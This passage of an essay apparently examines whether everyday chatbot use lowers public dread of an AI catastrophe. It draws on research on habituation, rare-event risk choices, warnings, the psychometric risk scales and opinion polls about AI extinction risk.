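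The boundary between habituation and learning that something is safe may not be sharp. *Habituation as optimal filtering* starts from the observation that defensive reactions have drawbacks. The plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when touched, which interferes with photosynthesis. In steady rain, the leaflets reopen despite the constant tapping. If habituation is generally a way of sorting threats from harmless disturbances, then even a fading reflex is a crude form of learning that something is safe. But a chatbot user would still have evidence only about the disturbances they had met.

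### The failures most people never see

People can also become calm because the dangerous event is too rare for most of them to encounter. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake, such as giving dangerous medical advice, an average of once in every 10,000 uses, and that each use is independent. About 90% of people who used it 1,000 times, or about eleven times a day for three months, would then never see a serious mistake (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

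Among 100 million such users, about 90.5 million would have seen no failures and 9.5 million would have seen at least one. Each person in the smaller group would have seen a failure rate of at least one in 1,000, ten times the true rate. The average observed rate across all users would be about right, but nine in ten users would think the danger was zero if they relied only on their own records.

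In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

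In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Each group had only 25 people per problem, but choices differed in the direction the researchers expected in all six problems, by an average of 36 percentage points. People who read about a rare event chose as if it were more likely than it was, while those who learned from experience chose as if it were less likely.

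Small samples explain much of the difference. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. The chance of pressing seven times without seeing a 10% event is 0.9⁷, or 48%. All 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples correctly predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%.

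The finding has held up well. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a robust gap. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people's samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

If this process calms chatbot users, how long they use a chatbot should matter less than what happens while they use it. Someone who received dangerous advice last week should be more worried than an equally heavy user who never has, and also more worried than someone who received it two years ago. Habituation alone gives no reason to expect a difference between the two equally heavy users.

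The result is harder to extend to AI catastrophe. Neither users nor non-users have experienced one, so its absence gives users no extra evidence of safety. Users have more experience of chatbots behaving well, but this can affect their view of catastrophic risk only if they treat it as evidence about that risk.

Most people also know AI partly by experience and partly by description, since they have used a chatbot but only read about extinction. *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (2024) reports two experiments with a similar mixture, in which participants learned about one gamble from a description and the other by sampling its outcomes. They weighted the probabilities of both gambles in the same way. Laboratory gambles are very different from human extinction, but the result is a reason not to assume that chatbot users underweight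 the danger while people who read warnings overweight it.

Another problem is that these experiments mostly measure choices, while polls usually ask for opinions. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* describes people who chose as if a rare event hardly mattered, yet overestimated its probability when asked. Paying them for accurate estimates reduced the mismatch. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, re-examined this supposed mismatch and found that people's choices did fit their beliefs, although those beliefs could be wrong. If the mismatch between choices and beliefs is real, safe experience might make people use chatbots more freely without reducing the risk they report in a poll.

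### Warnings that lose their force

Warnings can lose their effect because people have heard too many of them or have had too many safe experiences. Only the first is warning fatigue. It could affect someone who reads every article about AI doom but never uses a chatbot, and would not affect a heavy user who ignores the news.

Studies of product warnings mainly concern safe experience and familiarity. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, calls the "familiarity effect" one of the field's most consistent findings. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. But people's sense of familiarity with a product is only loosely related to how much they have used it, so advertising might weaken a warning's effect on people who have never tried the product.

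Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied whether the timing of a warning matters. Their participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents, and the other nearly always paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $15. Some participants read a warning about the possible loss at the start, and others read it after 50 choices, with a note that the danger had been there all along.

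For the last 50 choices, everyone had the same warning. Over those choices, participants warned after the safe outcomes chose the risky button 19% more often than those warned before them, though the order would not matter to an ideally rational person. The researchers excluded the four people who had lost $15. The difference falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.10), but the researchers report that the pattern held across a series of five experiments. Choosing the risky button was not foolish, since it paid about 11.5 cents on average.

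They attribute the advantage of an early warning partly to habit: the warning makes people cautious from the start, and they then tend to keep making the same choices. In their medical example, when US regulators required a strong warning on the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. However, the two groups were self-selected, and patients who have taken a drug without trouble have real evidence about how they react to it.

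For AI, this suggests that warnings of catastrophe should have less effect on people who were already regular chatbot users when they first heard them. This prediction is more specific than one based on general fatigue because it depends on order. Two people who have heard the same number of warnings and used chatbots equally often should still react differently if only one of them was a regular user before the first warning.

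The evidence on the timing of warnings is mixed, though. Harvey, of University College London, and co-authors expected a warning label to have less effect on people who had more experience before seeing it. In their experiments, the amount of earlier experience made no difference, and the warnings sometimes increased risk-taking.

### Life beside a reactor

People who live near nuclear power stations spend years beside something that much of the public dreads. *From the familiar to the extraordinary* (Parkhill, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2010) examines the experience of people living near such stations in Britain. The study was part of a larger project at Bradwell, Oldbury and Hinkley, which included 82 long interviews in 2004 and 2007 and a survey of 1,326 people in 2008 (Pidgeon, 2011). The interviewers asked people to tell stories about their lives, which can reveal worries a rating scale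 would miss. *Researching Risk* (Henwood, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2010) discusses this method.

Residents mostly saw the power station as a familiar and ordinary part of local life, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear seen as 'part of the landscape'*. But a FutureLearn course on the research lists events that could disturb their ease, including terrorism, accidents elsewhere, an unexplained illness in the family or just a road closure near the plant. It quotes Parkhill and colleagues' description of "moments of anxiety, which bubbled to the surface" and lasted until the threat seemed to have passed.

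These episodes look much like dishabituation, in which a different event restores a response that had faded. But sensible people might also react this way to news. A terrorist attack abroad is some evidence that a reactor could become a target, and a closed road might mean that something has gone wrong at the plant. To an observer, renewed fear would look similar in people who had merely got used to the reactor and people who had judged it safe. Either way, the same residents could seem calm in one month's survey and frightened in the next.

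Familiarity is only one possible reason for the calm in communities near nuclear reactors. Pidgeon reports that support for nuclear power was generally higher in these communities than in national samples, but he lists economic benefits and trust in local managers as possible explanations alongside familiarity. People terrified of radiation may also have moved away or never moved in. Without interviews from before the reactors opened, researchers cannot tell how much anyone's fear had declined.

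### When a technology spreads quickly

Comparisons between countries suggest that how threatening people find a technology may depend on how fast it is growing as well as how common it is. In *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level*, Lima, Barnett and Vala (2005) used surveys from 25 countries in 2000 that asked how much various technologies and activities threatened the environment. They compared the answers with economic data on how widespread each one was. People saw less threat where a technology was more common, but more where it had been growing quickly. Concern was highest in countries where the technology was still fairly rare but had recently spread fast.

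Suppose every 10 percentage points of use lowers a country's concern by 1 point, and every percentage point of annual growth in use raises it by half a point. At 20% use and 4 points of growth, the two effects cancel out. If use later reaches 40% and is growing by 10 points a year, concern is 1 point higher than at the start. When use eventually reaches 70% and growth slows to 2 points, concern is 6 points lower than at the start. Concern would rise while the technology was spreading fastest and fall once most people had it, even though its actual danger had not changed.

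The numbers are invented, and the study compared countries at one point in time rather than following them over time. Countries where a technology is common also tend to be richer and may regulate it better, so their citizens may have had less to fear. The researchers found that general awareness of environmental problems helped explain both patterns, and concluded that a technology's prevalence doesn't directly reduce concern. The questions were also about harm to the environment rather than mass death. Still, if AI follows the same pattern, fear could fall later even if it rises during a boom in chatbot use.

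To tell whether people have got used to a problem or the problem has shrunk, researchers need to measure both concern and severity. *Dynamic Processes in Risk Perception* (Loewenstein and Mather, 1990) compared changes in public concern about nine social problems with changes in the severity of each. It also examined which psychological processes connected the two, and why concern followed some problems more accurately than others. If worry about burglary falls while the number of burglaries stays the same, people may have got used to burglary, but if both fall, people may just be well informed. Researchers could make the same comparison for harms that AI already causes, such as fraud using cloned voices, but not for an AI catastrophe, because there are no cases to count.

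## How a chatbot and an AI catastrophe differ in familiarity, choice and control

According to Premise 2, using a chatbot makes AI seem familiar, freely chosen and controllable. Whether it does depends on which AI the user has in mind. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter of complaint knows the program, chose to open it and can delete the draft. None of this applies to the far more capable systems in warnings of AI catastrophe.

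### Two hazards called AI

The table uses the nine scales from the 1978 study to compare the risks of using a chatbot to draft a letter, such as a wrong date or an insulting phrase, with the risk of losing control of a far more capable AI system. The ratings, from 1 to 7, illustrate how far apart the two hazards are. They are based on the reasons beside them, not on a survey.

| Scale, with the meaning of 7 | Using a chatbot to draft a letter | Losing control of a far more capable AI system | Reasons |
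|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness: involuntary | 1 | 7 | The user could write the letter unaided; a catastrophe would reach everyone |
| Immediacy: delayed | 2 | 5 | A bad draft appears within seconds; the mistakes behind a catastrophe might come years before the harm |
| Known to the people exposed: not known | 3 | 6 | Most users have seen a chatbot make mistakes; nobody has lived through a loss of control |
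| Known to science: not known | 3 | 6 | Researchers can count the errors in a thousand letters; they have no past catastrophes to count |
| Control: controllable | 6 | 1 | The user can edit or delete the draft; an ordinary person's skill or care would not prevent a catastrophe |
| Newness: old | 2 | 1 | Chatbots that write good letters date from the 2020s; the catastrophe has never happened |
| Deaths: many at once | 1 | 7 | A bad letter kills nobody; extinction kills everybody |
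| Dread: dreaded | 1 | 6 | People can think calmly about a bad letter; many find extinction terrifying, though to some it feels too unreal to fear |
| Severity: certain to be fatal | 1 | 6 | A lasting loss of control could be deadly, but some people might survive it |

The two hazards differ most on choice, control, dread and the two scales about death, and least on newness. Experience with chatbots would most naturally make AI feel less new and better understood, but these are among the qualities on which the two hazards differ least. People can reasonably dispute individual ratings, but some would have to change by several points before a catastrophe looked chosen or controllable.

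A mistake in the letter also does little harm until the user sends it, and the user can check the draft first and decide not to send it. An ordinary person has no such opportunity with an advanced AI system, because a company decides whether to build and run it, and outsiders may learn of a problem only afterwards. Someone who gave up chatbots would avoid any mistakes a chatbot might make in their letters, but would be just as exposed to a catastrophe.

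Researchers who study AI risks also distinguish using AI from being exposed to its risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed over three rounds rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each kind of risk, with "AI user" and "affected stakeholder" as separate groups. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, researchers have repeatedly found that the number of people exposed forms a third factor, beside dread and the unknown. As chatbots spread, AI becomes more familiar, but more people are exposed to its everyday faults.

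Choice and control may also need to be measured separately from dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) retested the nine scales and found that involuntary exposure and lack of control formed a separate factor for half of the risks. An overall dread score could therefore hide a change in either.

### What people rate when they rate AI

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine scales. The ratings are a useful baseline because the researchers finished collecting them on October 10, 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

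AI's scores are in the accompanying dataset, not the article, but repeating the ratings today would show how far AI has moved on each scale. A shift towards "voluntary" and "controllable" would be good evidence for part of premise 2, although it would not show that chatbot use caused it. Together, the nine scales predicted 82% of the differences in average perceived risk. Newness and lack of knowledge were about as closely related to the main, dread-like component as to the second one, so familiarity and dread may be harder to separate than the two-factor map suggests.

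Participants in this study saw only the words "artificial intelligence", so one might have thought of a spelling checker and another of *The Terminator*. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that single words and word pairs are poorly suited to capturing the context of a risk.

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey in which 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards. One was generative AI, defined as AI that produces text, images or videos, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples. On seven-point scales, generative AI had the highest average on the unknown factor, 4.50, compared with 3.56 for sharing information on social media. Its dread score, 4.39, was the fourth highest. Yet its overall risk score was only 3.94, above internet browsing (3.38) and far below the theft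 of login details (6.34).

More than two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used digital tools in their jobs still found generative AI the least familiar of these hazards, and also one of the least risky. Its perceived risk correlated with how much they dreaded it (0.47), but hardly at all with how unknown they found it (−0.05). Greater familiarity may therefore do little to reduce perceived risk, though this is one survey at one point in time. The comparison also somewhat favors generative AI, which most people use for harmless things, because malware and theft are harmful by definition.

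### A helper and a machine beyond control

Neither study covered catastrophe. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) included it among 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. The sample of 1,100 people approximated the German population. Each participant rated 15 statements chosen at random, so about 230 people rated each statement. They judged how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it was good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers from a six-point scale to one running from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

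| What AI does or becomes within ten years | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talks with older people who need care | 34.0 | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| helps with one's own tasks | 39.4 | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| diagnoses illnesses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| chooses patients' treatments | 29.7 | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 |
| decides things that affect people's lives on its own | 33.6 | 52.8 | −10.4 | −28.7 |
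| controls which messages reach people | 51.9 | 56.4 | −18.2 | −40.7 |
| decides whom to hire, promote or dismiss | 24.5 | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |
| is beyond human control | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |

Perceived risk is 55 points higher for an AI beyond human control than for an AI helper, or about 1.4 steps on the original scale. People who see little risk in a helpful AI evidently don't judge every kind of AI that way.

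Control may explain part of the pattern. Within medicine, participants saw much more risk in AI that decides on treatments than in AI that makes diagnoses. AI that always remains subordinate to people at work scored only 13.4 for risk. However, the researchers did not ask how much control or choice participants thought they would have, and a bad treatment decision may do more harm than a bad diagnosis. When asked what the main aim of AI governance should be, 45.3% of participants chose human control and supervision, while 13.0% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

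People rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than AI in hiring, which is odd. They may have done so because they thought destruction unlikely, although likelihood and risk were not significantly correlated across the 71 statements as a whole. People may also find it easier to imagine a rejected job application than their own extinction. DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of universities in Zurich, describes three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity.

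Finding a chatbot useful could make someone much more positive about AI without making it seem any safer. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) used the same German sample to calculate how strongly each person's average risk and benefit ratings predicted their average rating of overall value. Benefit had a weight of 0.70 and risk a weight of −0.36, so benefit counted about twice as much. However, people who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.64), as the affect heuristic would predict.

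The same article compares the public with 119 academic AI experts, who are far more familiar with AI through their work than most chatbot users are. On average, the experts saw less risk (19.3 against the public's 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 against −5.2). Risk also counted for less in their overall judgments (a weight of −0.20, compared with 0.62 for benefit). Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be the reason. Self-selection could also explain the difference.

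Experts and the public differed mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen. Experts rated the likelihood of AI escaping human control at −24.2, while the public rated it at 18.1. For the likelihood of AI destroying humanity, the ratings were −76.0 from experts and −19.8 from the public. Their ratings of the risk of lost control were much closer, at 43.9 from experts and 57.2 from the public. The article's discussion describes the public as more negative about AI destroying humanity, but its full list of ratings shows the opposite, with experts giving an overall value of −80.8 and the public −43.4.

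Only about 25 experts rated each statement. If their answers to one statement varied as much as their answers overall, each average has a margin of error of about 25 points. The 13-point difference in the risk of lost control could be due to chance, but the differences in likelihood are probably too large for that. By comparison, experts rated self-driving cars 47 points less risky than the public did (−11.1 against 36.1). Familiarity could plausibly reassure people more about a machine they can watch on the road than about a future system, but one striking pair out of 71 is weak support for this idea.

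### Does familiarity make people more willing?

Some evidence suggests that familiarity has the effect premise 2 requires, but mostly for ordinary uses of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues, which found that familiarity and trust reduce the perceived risk of narrow AI (AI for specific tasks). In Brauner and colleagues' own German survey, people who reported more understanding of AI and more confidence in using it saw slightly less risk in AI overall. The correlation was −0.175, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in perceived risk between people.

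A Japanese survey by Tanibe (2026), *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, found that people who felt AI was close to their own lives were more accepting of the use of data in AI. It also found that people who pictured AI as something that follows rules were more concerned about unexpected risks. So feeling at ease with one part of AI doesn't necessarily remove other worries.

Willingness to use AI is also related to how people see it. Shortly after chatbots became popular, *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, 2023) reported two online experiments with 246 and 495 people. Participants' views of the risks and opportunities of AI applications correlated with how likely they were to use them, and their willingness differed between medicine, transport, media and psychology. The researchers recommended that later studies examine cause and effect.

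More recent researchers still ask about risk and willingness to adopt together. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), participants rated both for ten specific AI applications. The design reflects earlier findings that people judge a concrete situation differently from an abstract description, and most people know AI catastrophe only from descriptions.

### AI that people did not choose

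The chatbot user described so far chose to use one. An employee whose manager requires AI drafts for every customer email may become just as familiar with the technology, but could lose their job for refusing to use it. Their illustrative rating for voluntariness might be 5 or 6 instead of 1. Their sense of control may also fall if they are responsible for mistakes in drafts they had no time to check.

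The German ratings suggest that perceived risk depends on whether a worker uses AI or is subject to its decisions. AI as a personal helper scored 2.3 for risk, while AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals scored 58.0. Brauner and colleagues also cite research by Yigitcanlar, Degirmenci and Inkinen, who found that people trust AI more in their personal lives than when companies and governments use it.

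AI summaries in search results are a milder case of AI use that people did not choose. The closest German statement, AI that controls what messages people receive, scored 56.4 for risk. A search summary has much less power because the reader can scroll past it, so the rating indicates where people's discomfort lies more than how they feel about search engines.

When companies add AI to existing products, total use can grow much faster than voluntary use. Suppose 40 people in 100 use AI, all by choice. Later, 50 use it by choice and another 30 use it only because an employer or a search engine puts it in front of them. A survey would show that use had doubled, from 40% to 80%, but only ten more people would be using AI by choice, as premise 2 describes. The other 30 might have become more familiar with AI and more resentful of it.

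### Agents that act between instructions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without waiting for an instruction at each one. An agent handling a complaint might find the company's address, send the letter, read the reply and accept a refund, rather than only drafting the letter for the user to send. The user chooses the goal but not each action, and may see only the result.

If the task takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Someone who approved every step would have 50 chances to notice a mistake, compared with one if they read only the final message. The German public gave a risk score of 52.8 to AI that makes independent decisions affecting people's lives, although that describes a more powerful system than an assistant that handles refunds.

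People might not feel this loss of control. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes a study of 303 participants who began with mixed and contradictory attitudes to LLM agents. During the tasks, the researchers recorded whether participants noticed anything unusual and, separately, whether they could correctly identify it. The distinction is useful because users who notice nothing may feel fully in control when they aren't. They may even feel more powerful, since a single sentence from them can now make an agent do so much.

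Agents also resemble the systems in the warnings more than simple chatbots do, so experience with agents may affect views of catastrophe more, in either direction. Months of reliable service might make autonomous AI seem manageable, but an agent that deletes the wrong files would give its owner a small example of an AI doing something nobody wanted.

### Mistakes in front of the user

A visible error can strengthen or weaken a user's sense of control. Someone who spots a wrong date and corrects it has confirmed that they can catch mistakes. But if the chatbot apologises and then repeats the date, the user learns that corrections can fail, and if they discover the error a week after sending a letter that contains it, they learn that they can miss mistakes.

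Skilled users may underestimate their own risk. In the Italian study, workers compared their risk from cybersecurity threats with that of people of similar age and IT knowledge, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2 (much more at risk). The average was −1.12 among IT workers and −0.56 among the others. Both groups rated themselves safer than their peers, which cannot be true on average. Carbone and colleagues suggest that technical competence and good security habits can create an illusion of control. Experienced chatbot users could develop the same confidence about spotting errors, but this skill protects them only in their own conversations.

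A chatbot's mistake can also change how a user sees the company behind it. The user may reasonably wonder how developers who can't prevent a wrong date would control a much more powerful system. The workers rated generative AI high on the unknown factor, which suggests that it is the kind of technology whose small failures can become signal events.

### What premise 2 can claim

Premise 2 is plausible if it means that people who choose to use a chatbot and can check its work come to see that chatbot as familiar and controllable. It is less convincing for AI that employers require or for agents that work out of sight. Use of both can grow without giving people more choice or control.

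Using a chatbot doesn't give anyone a choice about whether companies build more powerful systems, or any control over those systems. Users may still feel that it does, because people call both "AI". Premise 3 concerns whether users carry their impression of chatbots over to AI catastrophe. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate both hazards on the nine scales before they start using a chatbot and again some months later. If only the chatbot ratings changed, users would have become more comfortable with chatbots without changing their view of the catastrophe.

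## What polls measure: likelihood, worry and priority

Someone who comes to dread an AI catastrophe less may think it less likely, worry about it less, or rank it lower among the problems they want solved. Pollsters measure all three, and news reports tend to call each of them fear or concern.

Likelihood here means how probable a person thinks an event is. Worry is how much the thought of it troubles them, and priority is how important they consider it compared with other problems. People often rate the same risk high on one of these measures and low on another. A nervous flyer may be terrified while accepting that the plane will almost certainly land safely. A homeowner in San Francisco may expect a major earthquake in their lifetime but hardly ever think about it, and spend their savings on a new kitchen rather than on reinforcing the house.

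### Likely, but not a top issue

Many American voters seem to think an AI catastrophe is likely without making AI a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

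Voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity were apparently little more inclined than other voters to call it a top issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without prioritising AI, about 2% both thought it likely and prioritised AI, which is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2/27). Of the remaining 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two issues (4/73). Rounding makes both results imprecise.

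Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for the magazine, argued that the danger "stays theoretical" while voters see no effect on their own lives. They expect opinion to move quickly if a crisis makes the danger real. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest other obstacles, including that people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. Either explanation could be true even if nobody had grown used to chatbots. A voter can also care a good deal about AI and still leave it out of their top two issues because rent and healthcare come first.

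Catastrophic risks in general rank low in polls about priorities. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Answers about advances in computers and technology reached 1% in April 2026 and stayed below half a percent in the other six months from January to July. But the environment, pollution and climate change together never exceeded 1% either, and nuclear weapons don't have a category of their own. AI's low ranking is therefore poor evidence that chatbots have calmed people's fears about AI.

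Priority is also relative, so AI can fall in the rankings because petrol has become expensive, even if nobody feels differently about AI. A low rank can hide a rapid rise in importance. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed Americans in January, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year.

### What people mean by "concerned"

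Pollsters most often ask how concerned people are. In April 2023, 46% of US adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that such an answer could mean at least three things: the person thinks extinction is probable, thinks it would be terrible if it happened, or feels anxious about it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million might still say "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad.

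Rethink Priorities distinguished worry from likelihood in its own survey of 2,444 US adults later that month. When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, 72% answered only a little or not at all. This question covered all harms, including lost jobs, so worry about extinction alone was presumably less common. In answer to a separate question, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years.

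The survey also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry than expecting extinction within 50 years was. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may feel more able to do something about a threat such as losing their job, and so spend more time wondering how to adapt. If that is right, a sense of control can increase worry, which would count against premise 1. But the question about harm and good may just measure people's overall view of AI.

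Beliefs about an act of God show more clearly that people can think a catastrophe likely without worrying about it. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. An estimated 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to cause it, but only 42% were concerned about that. Presumably some believers expect the end of the world and are not troubled by it. For AI, the figures were almost the same, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned.

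### Deadlines, lists and blank spaces

A likelihood figure is hard to interpret without a deadline. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. YouGov's 44% came from a question asked the same month with no deadline. The two pollsters also offered different answer options, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap.

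Polls that offer only verbal options such as "likely" can also miss large changes in belief. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans gave the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 as a number. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Suppose using a chatbot lowers someone's estimate from 15% to 5%. They might describe both estimates as "slightly likely", so a verbal poll would show no change.

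Fewer people name AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they have to think of causes themselves than when they choose from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list and let them pick up to three causes, and about 17% chose AI or robots.

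The gap is larger than it looks, because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. The written answers should therefore have produced higher percentages, as they did for climate change, which only 38% picked from YouGov's list. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI's percentage may have been lower because people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or because they think of it but feel silly writing it down.

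Familiarity could therefore raise this measure, because a person who uses a chatbot every day has AI on their mind and may be less embarrassed to mention it, even if they think extinction no more likely than before. Asking only for the single most likely cause hides how likely people think the other causes are. In the 2023 US survey, only 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war, but someone who gave AI a 20% chance and nuclear war 25% would have been counted the same as someone who chose nuclear war and thought AI harmless.

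The way pollsters describe AI may also affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48% a few months later. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made respondents think of robots. It also offered fewer answer options. Rethink Priorities was not sure what caused the difference.

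### Two YouGov polls in April 2023

Some people complained that the earlier questions in YouGov's first poll might have frightened respondents before they reached the one about extinction. Within days, YouGov ran the second poll with several changes.

| | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 3 | April 7–11 |
| People questioned | 20,810 US adults | 1,000 US adult citizens |
| Earlier questions | Whether AI would overtake human intelligence; whether to pause some AI development, with a quotation about "profound risks to society and humanity" | How likely humanity was to end within various periods, from ten years to a million, and how concerned people were about this whatever the cause |
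| "Impossible" option | None | 10% said AI could not possibly end humanity, and YouGov did not ask them how concerned they were |
| Other threats | None | Eight, including nuclear weapons, climate change and an alien invasion |
| Very concerned about AI | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned about AI | 27% | 28% |

The total was 46% both times. This is good evidence that the first result didn't depend on the quotation about profound risks. It is weaker evidence that wording has no effect, because YouGov changed everything at once and some of the changes may have cancelled out. For example, dropping the quotation could have lowered concern and several questions about the end of humanity could have raised it. With 1,000 people, the second poll also had a margin of error of about three points.

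Naming a cause seems to have made people more concerned in the second poll. 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Logically, anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. A more recent YouGov survey found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The vaguer wording might account for all of the apparent fall from the 46% concerned about AI in 2023.

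YouGov also tested the effect of wording by randomly giving people one of three versions of the question about a pause in AI development. Support was 57% for a plain version, 61% for the original with its quotation about profound risks, and 60% for one that added the critics' reply. The original wording had drawn 69% support in the first poll, and that eight-point drop was larger than the four-point range across the three versions. News of the open letter may have faded, or new questions asked before this one may have changed people's answers. Chance may also have contributed, since each version went to only about 330 people.

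### Catastrophe and present harms

Worry about AI in general can rise while fear of catastrophe stays the same. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Someone with that worry may give a gloomier answer to any broad question about AI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied the two kinds of danger separately in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the three experiments mentioned earlier online between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to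 keep the tone the same across topics.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which could easily be chance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. Even so, participants rated present harms higher than existential risks, both for what AI could do and for what was likely to happen within ten years.

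Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, as critics often claim. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result was just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this effect.

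The experiments also show how hard it is to measure one thing at a time. In the first, the researchers asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They later suspected that this wording mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked separately how likely each outcome was and how significant it would be. Participants then rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they had scored misinformation and job losses so high that a scale that stops at ten left little room for anything worse.

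Hoes and Gilardi describe the higher ratings for present harms as greater concern. But the ratings cover capability, likelihood and impact, which are judgements about AI, so they don't show how anxious anyone felt. Pollsters who ask about concern directly get a similar ordering. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

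If five headlines can move ratings by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a week of alarming news might well move a national poll and so affect comparisons between polls over time. The experiments don't show how long such an effect lasts.

### Which measure the claim needs

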